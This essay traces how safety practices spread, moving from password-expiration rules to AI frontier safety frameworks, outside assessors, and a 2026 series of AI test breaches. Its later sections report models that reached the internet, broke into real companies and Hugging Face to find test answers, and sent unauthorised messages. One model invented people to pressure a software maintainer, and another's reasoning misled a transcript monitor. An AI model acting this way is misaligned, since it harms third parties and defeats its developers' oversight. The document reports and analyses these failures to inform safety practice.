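In computer security, mandatory password changes became standard long before anyone measured their effect. For decades, many organisations made their staff change passwords every few months. The reasoning was sound but incomplete. An attacker who stole a password would lose access when the user changed it, and when computers were slow, an attacker might need months to crack a password, by which time the user would have changed it.

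*The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (Zhang, Monrose and Reiter, 2010) cites a 1985 US Department of Defense guideline as an early example of the rule that users must change their passwords regularly. By 2010 nearly everyone in the field accepted the rule, though Zhang and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to measure whether it kept attackers out. They made the first large attempt, using old accounts from the University of North Carolina, where users had to choose a new password every three months.

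The researchers started with encrypted passwords from 10,374 accounts and cracked at least one in most of them. They then checked whether someone who knew a user's old password could work out a later one by making small changes, such as turning "tar!heel1" into "tar!heel2". In the 7,752 accounts they could use, this worked 41% of the time and took less than three seconds on average with unlimited guesses. In 17% of accounts, an attacker would have needed fewer than five guesses on average, few enough to try on a live login page.

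These accounts may have had weaker passwords than the ones the researchers left out. But even if the attack had failed on every excluded account, it would have worked on about 31% of the total.

The rule gave some protection. An attacker with a stolen password could otherwise have kept access to every account until the user happened to change it, but under the rule this attack failed in 59% of the accounts studied. Changing a password does nothing, however, against an attacker who does all the damage on the first day. The rule also annoys people, and some find ways around it. One user reportedly kept changing a password until the system accepted the old favourite again.

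Earlier studies had reported that frequent password changes led people to write their passwords down or choose simpler ones. Zhang and colleagues couldn't test whether the passwords were simpler, because they had no comparable data from a system without the rule. They still concluded that it might be best to drop the rule, perhaps in return for requiring much stronger passwords. *Revisiting Password Rules*, a later review by Zhang-Kennedy, Chiasson and van Oorschot (2016), also questioned whether this and other traditional rules protected accounts against real attacks.

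The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose guidelines many organisations follow, turned against the rule in 2017, advising them not to make people change passwords periodically. NIST explained that people tend to change their passwords in predictable ways and attackers can apply the same changes, so the practice creates a false sense of security.

NIST's current *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) are stricter because they replace "should not", which in NIST's terms discourages a practice, with "shall not", which forbids it for anyone who wants to comply. Organisations must still force a change when there is evidence that someone has compromised a password.

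About 25 years passed between the 1985 guideline and the first large measurement, and another seven before NIST changed its advice. The 2010 study might have ended the rule if only a cascade had kept it in place. The rule probably lasted longer because organisations also had to satisfy auditors, customers and written standards. According to Rolling Thunder Security, a security website, many other standards cite NIST's guidelines or borrow their wording. A mistake in one document can therefore spread to thousands of organisations, and a correction can spread the same way, though more slowly.

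In September 2024, seven years after the reversal, Hickford told NIST that many security professionals still thought it recommended password expiration (*Clarify recommendations about password expiration*, 2024). Hickford asked NIST to add the sentence "Passwords SHALL NOT expire," but the final version doesn't include it.

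## What AI developers and deployers have copied since 2023

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made voluntary promises to the White House, such as testing models before release and sharing information about risks. Two months later, eight more companies made promises that mirrored the first seven's, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023). Over the next two years, developers copied the more detailed frontier safety framework from each other.

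### How frontier safety frameworks spread

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023 and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy. The company credited METR, a nonprofit evaluator then called ARC Evals, with originating the approach. The policy consists mainly of if-then rules. For example, if tests show that a model could substantially help someone build a biological weapon, Anthropic must have certain safeguards in place before releasing it. The original policy also committed the company to pause if its safeguards did not keep up with its models' capabilities.

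OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The companies named their danger levels differently but kept the same if-then structure.

Governments then encouraged the rest of the industry to follow. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish how they would measure the risks of their most advanced models. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* quotes a British minister as saying that leading companies had also committed not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce.

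Twelve companies eventually published safety frameworks. Six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had promised one but not published it when Lily Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI wrote *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. DeepSeek and Alibaba had neither promised nor published one.

Frameworks now also have legal force in some places. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria.

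A law that fines companies for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. It is hard to break a promise that says "we may consider pausing" instead of "we will pause." The fine is small for these companies, at 0.2% of the $500 million in annual revenue that brings a developer under the law, but their lawyers will probably still prefer the vaguer wording.

### What the frameworks share and where they differ

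Most of the twelve companies monitor two to four kinds of danger. The usual ones are cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which includes models that do AI research on their own. Ten of the twelve explain reasonably clearly how they decide whether to develop or release a model.

The details vary much more. Google DeepMind is the only company that covers all four dangers. OpenAI divides loss of control into narrower problems, such as a model copying itself or hiding its abilities during tests. Meta publishes concrete scenarios of how a model could lead to a catastrophe. Cohere excludes radiological and nuclear risks, as well as models that copy themselves, because it considers research on their likelihood still immature.

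The companies also leave out some of the same practices. Nine of the twelve scored zero for committing to look for kinds of danger nobody has thought of yet, and the other three scored at most 10%. In its first framework, which was one of the earliest, OpenAI included a dedicated effort to find new categories of risk and said its existing list was almost certainly incomplete. The other companies did not adopt this practice, and OpenAI later dropped it.

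### The peer ceiling

Stelling and colleagues scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A criterion might be whether a company says how much risk it is willing to accept, or whether its board has a risk committee. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more reviewed the scores.

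Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. The criteria describe what mature industries do, so these low scores don't mean that the companies did badly compared with other AI developers.

The researchers also calculated what they call the peer ceiling by taking the highest score any company achieved on each criterion and combining these scores using the same weights. A company would score 54%, three times the median, just by adopting the best existing version of every practice.

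| Area | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling | Ceiling minus median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% | 55 points |
| Treatment (safeguards and monitoring) | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% | 33 points |
| Identification (finding the risks) | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% | 31 points |
| Analysis (measuring risks and setting limits) | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% | 22 points |

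Companies could close more of the gap in governance because other industries have already worked out much of it. Banks, airlines and nuclear plants have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades, and an AI developer can write the same arrangements into its framework without solving any scientific problem. G42, an Emirati company, scored 90% for a management committee that includes its head of technology risk and its chief lawyer.

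Risk analysis is harder to copy because nobody has a good version yet. Every company scored below 25% on stating, in terms outsiders could check, how much risk it would accept. A company that wanted to copy a rule such as "we accept a one in a million yearly chance of a catastrophe" would find no rival with one and no accepted way to measure that chance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies may need to adopt governance practices that already exist, while risk analysis may need new methods.

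The same pattern appears among the safeguards. The peer ceiling is 74% for preventing model theft, where developers can borrow from ordinary computer security, but 40% for preventing misuse of models that customers can already access.

But most companies have not adopted even the governance practices that are easy to copy. Eight of the twelve scored zero for having an executive responsible for risk, and seven scored zero for internal audit. One possible reason is that these practices limit the power of the people who would have to approve them. For example, a strong risk committee might later reject the plans of the chief executive who created it.

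Companies that copied only the most famous developers would also miss some of the best practices. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. NVIDIA, for instance, commits to regular safety drills. But a company with less capable models can make ambitious promises more easily, since it may never have to carry them out.

The ceiling probably overstates how much better the best practices are. If all twelve companies were equally good on a criterion, and the researchers' scores varied around the true value with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be about 16 points too high on average. Reviewing the scores reduces this error but can't remove it. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third.

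Most importantly, the scores describe what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing test results. Another company might have excellent safeguards and say little about them. The criteria also check whether a process exists, not whether it works, so a company could keep a promise that scores well without reducing harm.

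### Copying downwards

Developers can also copy each other's lower standards, and several frameworks explicitly allow this. In the version Stelling and colleagues assessed, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then add little extra risk. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promises to announce this publicly and to keep its own safeguards stronger than that developer's.

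A serious argument for such clauses is that if attackers can already use one developer's model to learn how to make a dangerous virus, a second developer may prevent very little harm by having its own model refuse to explain. The second developer will still lose customers whenever its safeguards block harmless questions. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, has also warned that fixed thresholds could put careful developers at a disadvantage.

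But every company can make the same argument. Suppose twelve developers each release a model that adds 5% to the risk already present. Each can truthfully say that its contribution is small, but together they raise the risk by about 80%. The argument also works poorly for accidents. If a developer's model breaks into somebody's computer during a test, it does just as much damage whether or not a rival's model could have done the same.

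Some companies have also weakened their promises when revising their frameworks. Two of the twelve, xAI and Google DeepMind, published new versions during the study, and both lost points on several criteria. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. By August it said only that it might give outside testers some unredacted documents.

Google DeepMind's second version covered a model that could double the pace of AI research compared with 2020–2024. The third replaced this with a model that could substantially accelerate research "from historical rates", and no longer named the three councils responsible for decisions. Neither company clearly explained these changes. Outsiders can't tell whether the companies learned that their original rules were badly designed or wanted more freedom.

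Anthropic gave a much longer explanation when version 3 of its policy, published in February 2026, removed its commitment to pause regardless of what other developers did. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. This could well be true, but it also means that Anthropic, which started the spread of these frameworks, concluded that it could not keep their most demanding promise alone.

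### Outside assessors

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside assessors who would work inside AI companies and could publish their key findings without the company editing them. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised similar access on 12 September. Mowshowitz (2026) describes Altman's promise as a response to Anthropic's pledge in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

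On 29 September the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement with President Trump. Duball summarises it in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* as a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls.

The signatories wrote that they "believe" each company "should" adopt these measures. The Council on Foreign Relations article *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by a former official who negotiated binding security agreements with companies, points out that this wording commits them to nothing. Their only firm promise, and the only place they use the word "will", is to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The accord doesn't require anyone to show that those practices work.

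Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the accord as a path towards a standard that the industry would enforce on itself. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight to succeed.

Anthropic and METR announced their arrangement on 15 October. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it has started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR will publish its results. Anthropic explains that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and report their conclusions.

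A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four groups have narrower access. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI checking whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.

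NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) notes that the programme appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by early December Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot and that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but thinks the programme falls short of the pledge.

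### What assessors may publish

An assessor's findings can help other developers only if those developers can read them. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what assessors could publish, even after promising them independence. The companies feared that assessors might take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having staff watch the assessors and barring assessors from working at two developers at once.

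Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports how both companies defended themselves. Anthropic said that assessors it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, but new ones need its approval while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports, and that assessors could say when it had made large cuts.

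The terms of METR's work at Anthropic have changed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that allowed Anthropic to block publication. The company did not block the review or remove anything from it, but the reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal report, not the evidence behind it.

By November METR had much better access and published more awkward conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated AI research. Someone who read only Anthropic's report could not have known that METR disagreed about the threshold.

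METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to keep out confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still disclose the removals and describe some of what was missing.

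Anthropic's reason is sensible because publishing the details might speed up the race. However, a rival that wants to copy a safety practice often needs the same details, such as what a test measured and how its results changed a decision. Reuters reports that the information developers consider trade secrets can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk. Barring assessors from working at two companies would create a similar problem, because the people best placed to compare two safeguards would see only one of them. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it may be able to compare some of their safeguards, if the companies let it publish the results.

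### Imitation, pressure or the same bad summer

OpenAI may have promised to give assessors access because Anthropic did, because both companies feared regulation, or because both were reacting to the same events. The evidence partly fits all three explanations.

The best evidence for imitation is the timing and wording of the promises. OpenAI's promise came within days of Anthropic's and offered the same kind of access. Both companies also chose METR, but they might have done so independently because few organisations have the expertise for this work.

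Government pressure had been building for weeks before either promise. On 4 August, after a series of incidents in which models broke into real systems, the White House met developers to discuss reviewing their models before release, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) notes that by early September lawmakers had proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act" in response to the break-ins. The prospect of a law might have prompted the promises, but the accord can't have, because the companies signed it afterwards.

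*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that a model's visa applications during an Anthropic test prompted the first action by the White House's AI task force. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR two days after the article appeared. Anthropic had begun working with METR long before, so the incident probably didn't cause the arrangement, but it may have affected when and how the company announced it.

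OpenAI presents its programme as fulfilling the accord and, as Mowshowitz points out, doesn't mention Altman's earlier and stronger promise. If OpenAI had mainly wanted to match Anthropic, it would probably have tried to offer the same access. Its decision to offer different access makes more sense if it was also trying to satisfy the accord, which calls for independent assessment but doesn't specify a level of access. Concerns about secrecy could also explain the difference.

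The remaining signatories may provide a clearer test of whether developers adopt these practices under pressure or by imitation. All six signatories have agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety-monitoring team by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). They must also announce a timeline for technical controls by then, and have minimum standards for those controls by the end of January. If Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI all hire auditors just before the deadline and give them as little access as the wording allows, pressure will seem the better explanation. If they offer the access that METR has at Anthropic, which nobody requires, imitation will seem more likely.

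The pledges are still voluntary, the companies choose their own auditors, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would benefit from strict rules on who may do this work, but the question is fair, because a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an assessor who never finds anything.

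### Deployers

Much less is known about how deployers choose their safety practices. They rarely publish frameworks, and there are too many deployers to compare their documents one by one. They could be copying other companies in their industry, keeping a model's default settings, or doing what a certificate requires.

Default settings probably have a large effect on which safety practices deployers adopt. For example, Microsoft has applied content filters by default to OpenAI's models on its cloud service, and customers have needed its approval to turn them off completely. A bank that keeps these filters has adopted the same practice as thousands of other customers, perhaps without anyone at the bank discussing it. A deployer that runs a downloadable model on its own computers has to add any filter itself.

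ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage AI, including who is responsible and how it assesses risks. Companies can pay an accredited auditor to certify that they meet it. The certificate covers a company's management system, so it doesn't show that the company's chatbot gives harmful answers less often than a competitor's. A deployer may still want one because a large customer asks for it.

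Researchers could find out which explanation matters most by recording the safeguards of a few hundred deployers. If deployers mostly keep default settings, those that buy from the same vendor should have similar safeguards, even in different industries. If they copy their peers, banks should have similar safeguards to other banks, whichever vendor they use. If they choose safeguards mainly to get certified, the safeguards should change shortly before an audit. Until someone collects this data, claims that deployers follow "industry best practice" are hard to check.

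### Anthropic's race to the top

Anthropic has long argued that copying among developers can make the whole industry safer, a process it calls a "race to the top". A frontier company adopts a safety practice and shows that it can still compete. Customers, employees and governments then ask other developers why they don't do the same, and the others follow. The first company loses its advantage, but Amodei regards this as success because the aim is for every developer to behave well. That company can then look for the next practice.

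The argument also helps to justify Anthropic's decision to build powerful models. A company that didn't build them could criticise frameworks or propose better ones, but it couldn't show that a leading developer can follow one and stay in business.

The record since 2023 supports the first part of this argument. OpenAI published a safety framework three months after Anthropic, and within about two years most leading Western developers had one. California later made frameworks compulsory for large developers. Altman's promise about assessors followed Amodei's within days. Anthropic's example very likely had some influence, though METR originated the idea of frameworks and governments pushed for them in Seoul.

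Other developers have copied the names of these practices faster than their content. The median framework scored about half as high as Anthropic's, and the two that were revised during the study both became vaguer. OpenAI's assessors got less access than METR did at Anthropic. Customers and lawmakers can easily see whether a developer has a framework or an assessor, but they need time and expertise to judge how good it is.

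Cost seems to explain where the race to the top stops. If a safety framework costs a developer $5 million and brings in $50 million of business from customers who want one, rivals will copy it quickly. A six-month pause might cost billions, and customers would repay very little of that, so nobody would copy a company that paused alone. Anthropic used a similar argument when it dropped its own commitment to pause alone. The race may therefore work well for cheap, visible practices but fail for the expensive ones that the most dangerous models could require, unless a law or binding agreement makes everyone pay at once.

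Anthropic's presence at the frontier might also speed up the race it hopes to improve. Its models push competitors to release better ones sooner, which could leave all the companies less time for testing. Anthropic replies that others would build these models anyway. No one can settle the question, because no one can observe how fast and how carefully OpenAI and Google would have moved without Anthropic.

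## The 2026 test breaches and how other developers responded

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed a serious safety failure, and Anthropic responded by searching its own records for similar ones and found three. OpenAI, Meta and Google soon learned of related cases involving their own models, and further searches continued to find more until October. This is the most complete example so far of AI developers learning from a competitor's failure.

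In most of these cases, the models were taking tests of their hacking skills. Developers usually switch off some of the public version's safeguards for such tests, because they would stop the model from showing what it can do. The main protection left is the test environment, a set of computers that normally has no connection to the outside world.

### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, reported that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible. During a hacking test, the models had used previously unknown software flaws to reach the internet, then broken into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers.

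Others in the industry wanted to know much more. Helen Toner, who runs a research centre at Georgetown University, said OpenAI should share the details "so we can learn from it rather than blowing past it" (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). A week after OpenAI's disclosure, Hugging Face had published a 23-page report, while OpenAI had added a seven-bullet update (Fortune, 2026).

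OpenAI published its full account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. It says the company had missed earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw a model exchanging unauthorised messages with others and getting internet access it shouldn't have had. In early July the models' activity caused an outage, and the security team closed some of the routes the models had used. But the leaders handling the outage didn't know about the messages or understand what they meant. Testing resumed, the models regained internet access by 8 July, and within days they had broken into Hugging Face's systems.

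The people who could stop a failure may therefore not know about it, even when their colleagues have seen it. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's public disclosure.

### Anthropic searches its own records

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure and more than a month before OpenAI's full report. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company checked 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the first day, had identified three breaches by the second, and published its findings on 30 July.

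In the most damaging case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the test's fictional target, and obtained several hundred rows of data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. In the third, a research model that couldn't reach its intended target broke into an unrelated company's application.

Anthropic had been looking for models that broke out of a sealed environment, as OpenAI's had, but found that its own models had used an internet connection that someone had left open. Axios had to correct its story because the models hadn't escaped from anything. OpenAI's first disclosure was therefore enough to prompt Anthropic to look, even though it was sketchy and described a different fault.

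Without the review, these breaches might never have been discovered. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Hugging Face did notice the attack on its systems, but it is an AI company with its own security team, which used AI agents to detect and investigate the attack. Whether a failure is discovered can depend on how well equipped the victim is to detect it.

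The breaches were also rare, occurring in six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that before July the company had generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts after the fact. A random 1% sample would have about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six runs, and a 10% sample would have only a 47% chance.

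### One vendor behind four developers' breaches

All three of Anthropic's breaches happened in tests built by Irregular, a security company that tests unreleased models for several developers. On 27 July, Anthropic told Irregular what it had found. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had broken into a real website during one of Irregular's tests. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on 4 August and said it was separate from the Hugging Face breach. Meta disclosed a case a week after Anthropic did.

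Google was the last of the four developers to confirm a breach. On 18 September it said that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May, also during an Irregular test. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular confirmed the breaches at all four developers were part of the same issue, and that it had told the developers in late July.

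"One issue" slightly simplifies what happened. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single test scenario, in which its engineers invented a company name without realising that it matched a real website. This explains the Opus 4.7 case, and OpenAI and Google described the same kind of mix-up, but Anthropic's other breaches came from different scenarios. All the breaches shared one fault, an internet connection that the developers thought was closed.

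It isn't entirely clear whose mistake that was. Anthropic and OpenAI describe a misconfiguration. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, cites an unnamed source who said that the developers and Irregular had never fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards, and that these tests typically used the internet. If so, each side could have followed its own procedures and still left the connection open.

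Sharing a vendor made this a common-cause failure, but it also helped the developers learn of the problem. After Anthropic told Irregular about it, Irregular could warn its other customers, and OpenAI heard within two days. If each developer had used its own vendor, OpenAI, Meta and Google would each have had to search for the problem on their own.

The public often waited much longer:

| Breach | When it happened | When the developer or tester found out | When it became public |
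|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | From 11 July | 19–20 July | 16 July (OpenAI's role on 21 July) |
| Anthropic's first three | From April | 23–24 July | 30 July |
| Google | May | Late July | 18 September |
| Anthropic's fourth | January | August or early September | September |

Google didn't think the breaches required public disclosure, according to *The Irish Times*' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Google confirmed them after *The Wall Street Journal* asked. Irregular waited for its customers to comment before publishing its account.

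The delay probably didn't cause more breaches in Irregular's tests, because Irregular says it had fixed the problem before Anthropic's disclosure. But the delay distorted the public record for 50 days. In early September, Google was one of the few leading developers with no known breach of this kind. A company looking for the safest testing practices to copy might well have chosen Google's, although Google had used the same vendor and had the same accident.

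The late disclosure also affects how much readers can conclude from the four cases. Constantin points out that four developers separately losing control of their models would be evidence about the models, while a single badly configured test environment reveals more about how developers manage their suppliers. Anyone who counted the four cases as independent would have overestimated the evidence about the models. But there was other evidence about the models, some of it from a British government body.

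### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

On 25 July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, started a new round of hacking tests. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach four days earlier, and Anthropic had already stopped its own tests. AISI gave the models internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would.

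AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions that models aimed at real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

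AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour. They relied on general security monitoring because AISI had no system for watching the tests as they ran.

AISI says open internet access and disabled safeguards had been common practice in tests of frontier models. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The practice had apparently caused no trouble, but few testers had been looking for trouble, and the earlier models had been less capable of causing it.

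### More searching finds more failures

In August, while gathering transcripts for METR to examine, Anthropic's staff found a batch of tests with internet access that their July review had missed. One of these tests contained a fourth breach, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Preparing for the outside review had exposed the failure before METR began its investigation.

In September, Anthropic reported a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known breaches again and no others as serious.

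Finding all four breaches is encouraging, but a search that catches only half of all breaches would still find all four about 6% of the time. The people who designed this search also already knew about those four. Because Anthropic was looking for breaches of similar severity, lesser failures could still go unreported. The false tip to the Philadelphia police and the forms that a model submitted to a government website became public only in October.

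By late July, OpenAI had also found a few cases in which its models used other people's publicly exposed login details. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, later revealed that an OpenAI agent had got into a health statistics portal on 18 June. He complained that the company had taken too long to disclose it, though the portal held no personal information. OpenAI also discovered that its models had used US government websites in unexpected ways, but found no sign that they had compromised the sites. The next day it paused training of its most advanced models.

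Outsiders were also searching. Transluce found signs of clumsy, apparently failed attempts to hack a Canadian government website in May and June, but ABC News notes that Transluce did not confidently attribute them to OpenAI.

Many of these incidents happened in the spring or earlier, and the companies had started looking harder, so the long list does not show that the models became more dangerous between July and October. The list is also probably biased towards Anthropic and OpenAI, which searched widely and published a lot of what they found.

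### Anthropic changes its explanation

On 30 July Anthropic described its breaches as closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models' values. It had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, so they arguably had good reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. The newest of the three models stopped its attack when it realised that its target was real, which Anthropic took as grounds for cautious optimism.

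By September Anthropic thought the models were also at fault, both for biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue) and for recklessness (pursuing the task even when this could do harm).

The strongest evidence concerned Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the information it had received during the breach, one piece at a time, and the copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the breach, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence in its written reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model admitted more often that it might do harm, but carried on about as often as before. It abandoned its plan to publish the harmful software only when told outright that the target was real, and even then it sometimes looked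 for a simulated way to do the same thing.

The good news from July, that the research model had stopped its attack, also looked weaker. When Anthropic re-ran the model from around that point, it usually continued the attack. Anthropic now thinks the original outcome may have been lucky.

Anthropic conceded that in July it had made stronger claims about what the models believed than their writing justified. It had wanted to publish quickly. A competitor that acted only on the July report might have checked its internet connections without changing how it trained its models. But waiting until September to publish would have been worse, because the connections needed checking immediately. Anthropic had warned that its first account reflected its understanding at the time, and readers needed to take that warning seriously.

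The September account has its own limits, because Anthropic relied heavily on AI graders to classify the models' answers and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. Anthropic also still believes that properly sealed test environments would have prevented the breaches, and this explanation and the September one can both be right.

Anthropic also found a training decision that had probably made things worse. Before releasing Mythos 5, it trained two versions, one with exercises that taught the model to accept failure when a task was impossible. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on safety tests, but the difference was within the usual variation. Staff found this version much more usable, and there was weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazier. Anthropic released the version without them and now considers this a mistake.

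In a later comparison, a version trained with more of these exercises averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, while the released model averaged 4.1. Anthropic had dropped a useful practice because its staff saw its drawbacks but not the problems it prevented.

### What each organisation changed

The organisations that described their fixes in detail chose similar ones:

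| Organisation | Isolation | Monitoring | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | More isolated test environments and tighter limits on internet access | Automated monitoring of the written reasoning of its more capable models in all training and tests where they use tools | Training models to stop when a task is broken or impossible; clearer rules for raising alarms |
| Anthropic | Stronger isolation for high-risk hacking tests | A system that blocks suspected escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person | Rules for outside testers; new safety tests before release |
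| Irregular | Disabled the affected test; stronger containment | More people reviewing what models do | Plans to agree on each test's set-up with customers and to recheck fictional names before each run |
| AISI | Internet access only with a specific reason | Real-time monitoring, which it is still introducing | Checks that tasks are solvable; an audit of past tests |

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the company is centralising its incident response. For the most serious alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This addresses the failure in May, when a warning never reached the people who needed it.

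Google has said much less. It contacted the affected companies and worked with Irregular on the vendor's changes, according to Sabin. ABC News reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration in Irregular's test, but doesn't mention any changes Meta made.

Because the organisations had similar accidents, they may have arrived at similar fixes without copying each other. But Anthropic did learn directly from OpenAI, using the details it had published to build a simulation of the Hugging Face breach for testing its own models. Anthropic has also asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to follow its new rules. Since vendors like Irregular work for several developers, those rules could spread through them, much as the original fault did.

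Irregular argues that some tests need internet access to be realistic, because real attackers have it. A developer that seals off every test will have fewer accidents but may underestimate what its models can do. Anthropic's rules allow exceptions to isolation, and AISI plans finer controls on what its models can reach. None of the three has shown how much realism a sealed test loses.

### Evidence that the fixes work

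Most of the evidence comes from applying the fixes to the July breaches after the fact. OpenAI found that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face. This is promising, but OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour, so they may do worse on an unfamiliar breach.

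Anthropic's new real-time monitoring system reliably caught the behaviour in its breaches. But a separate system that reviews transcripts afterwards would have missed Mythos 5, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions with the reasoning included and about 50% without it. Removing the reasoning isn't a general solution, though. The same monitor could catch the research model only because that model had written about the harm it was doing. A developer that copies a set-up because it worked on one breach could easily find that it fails on the next.

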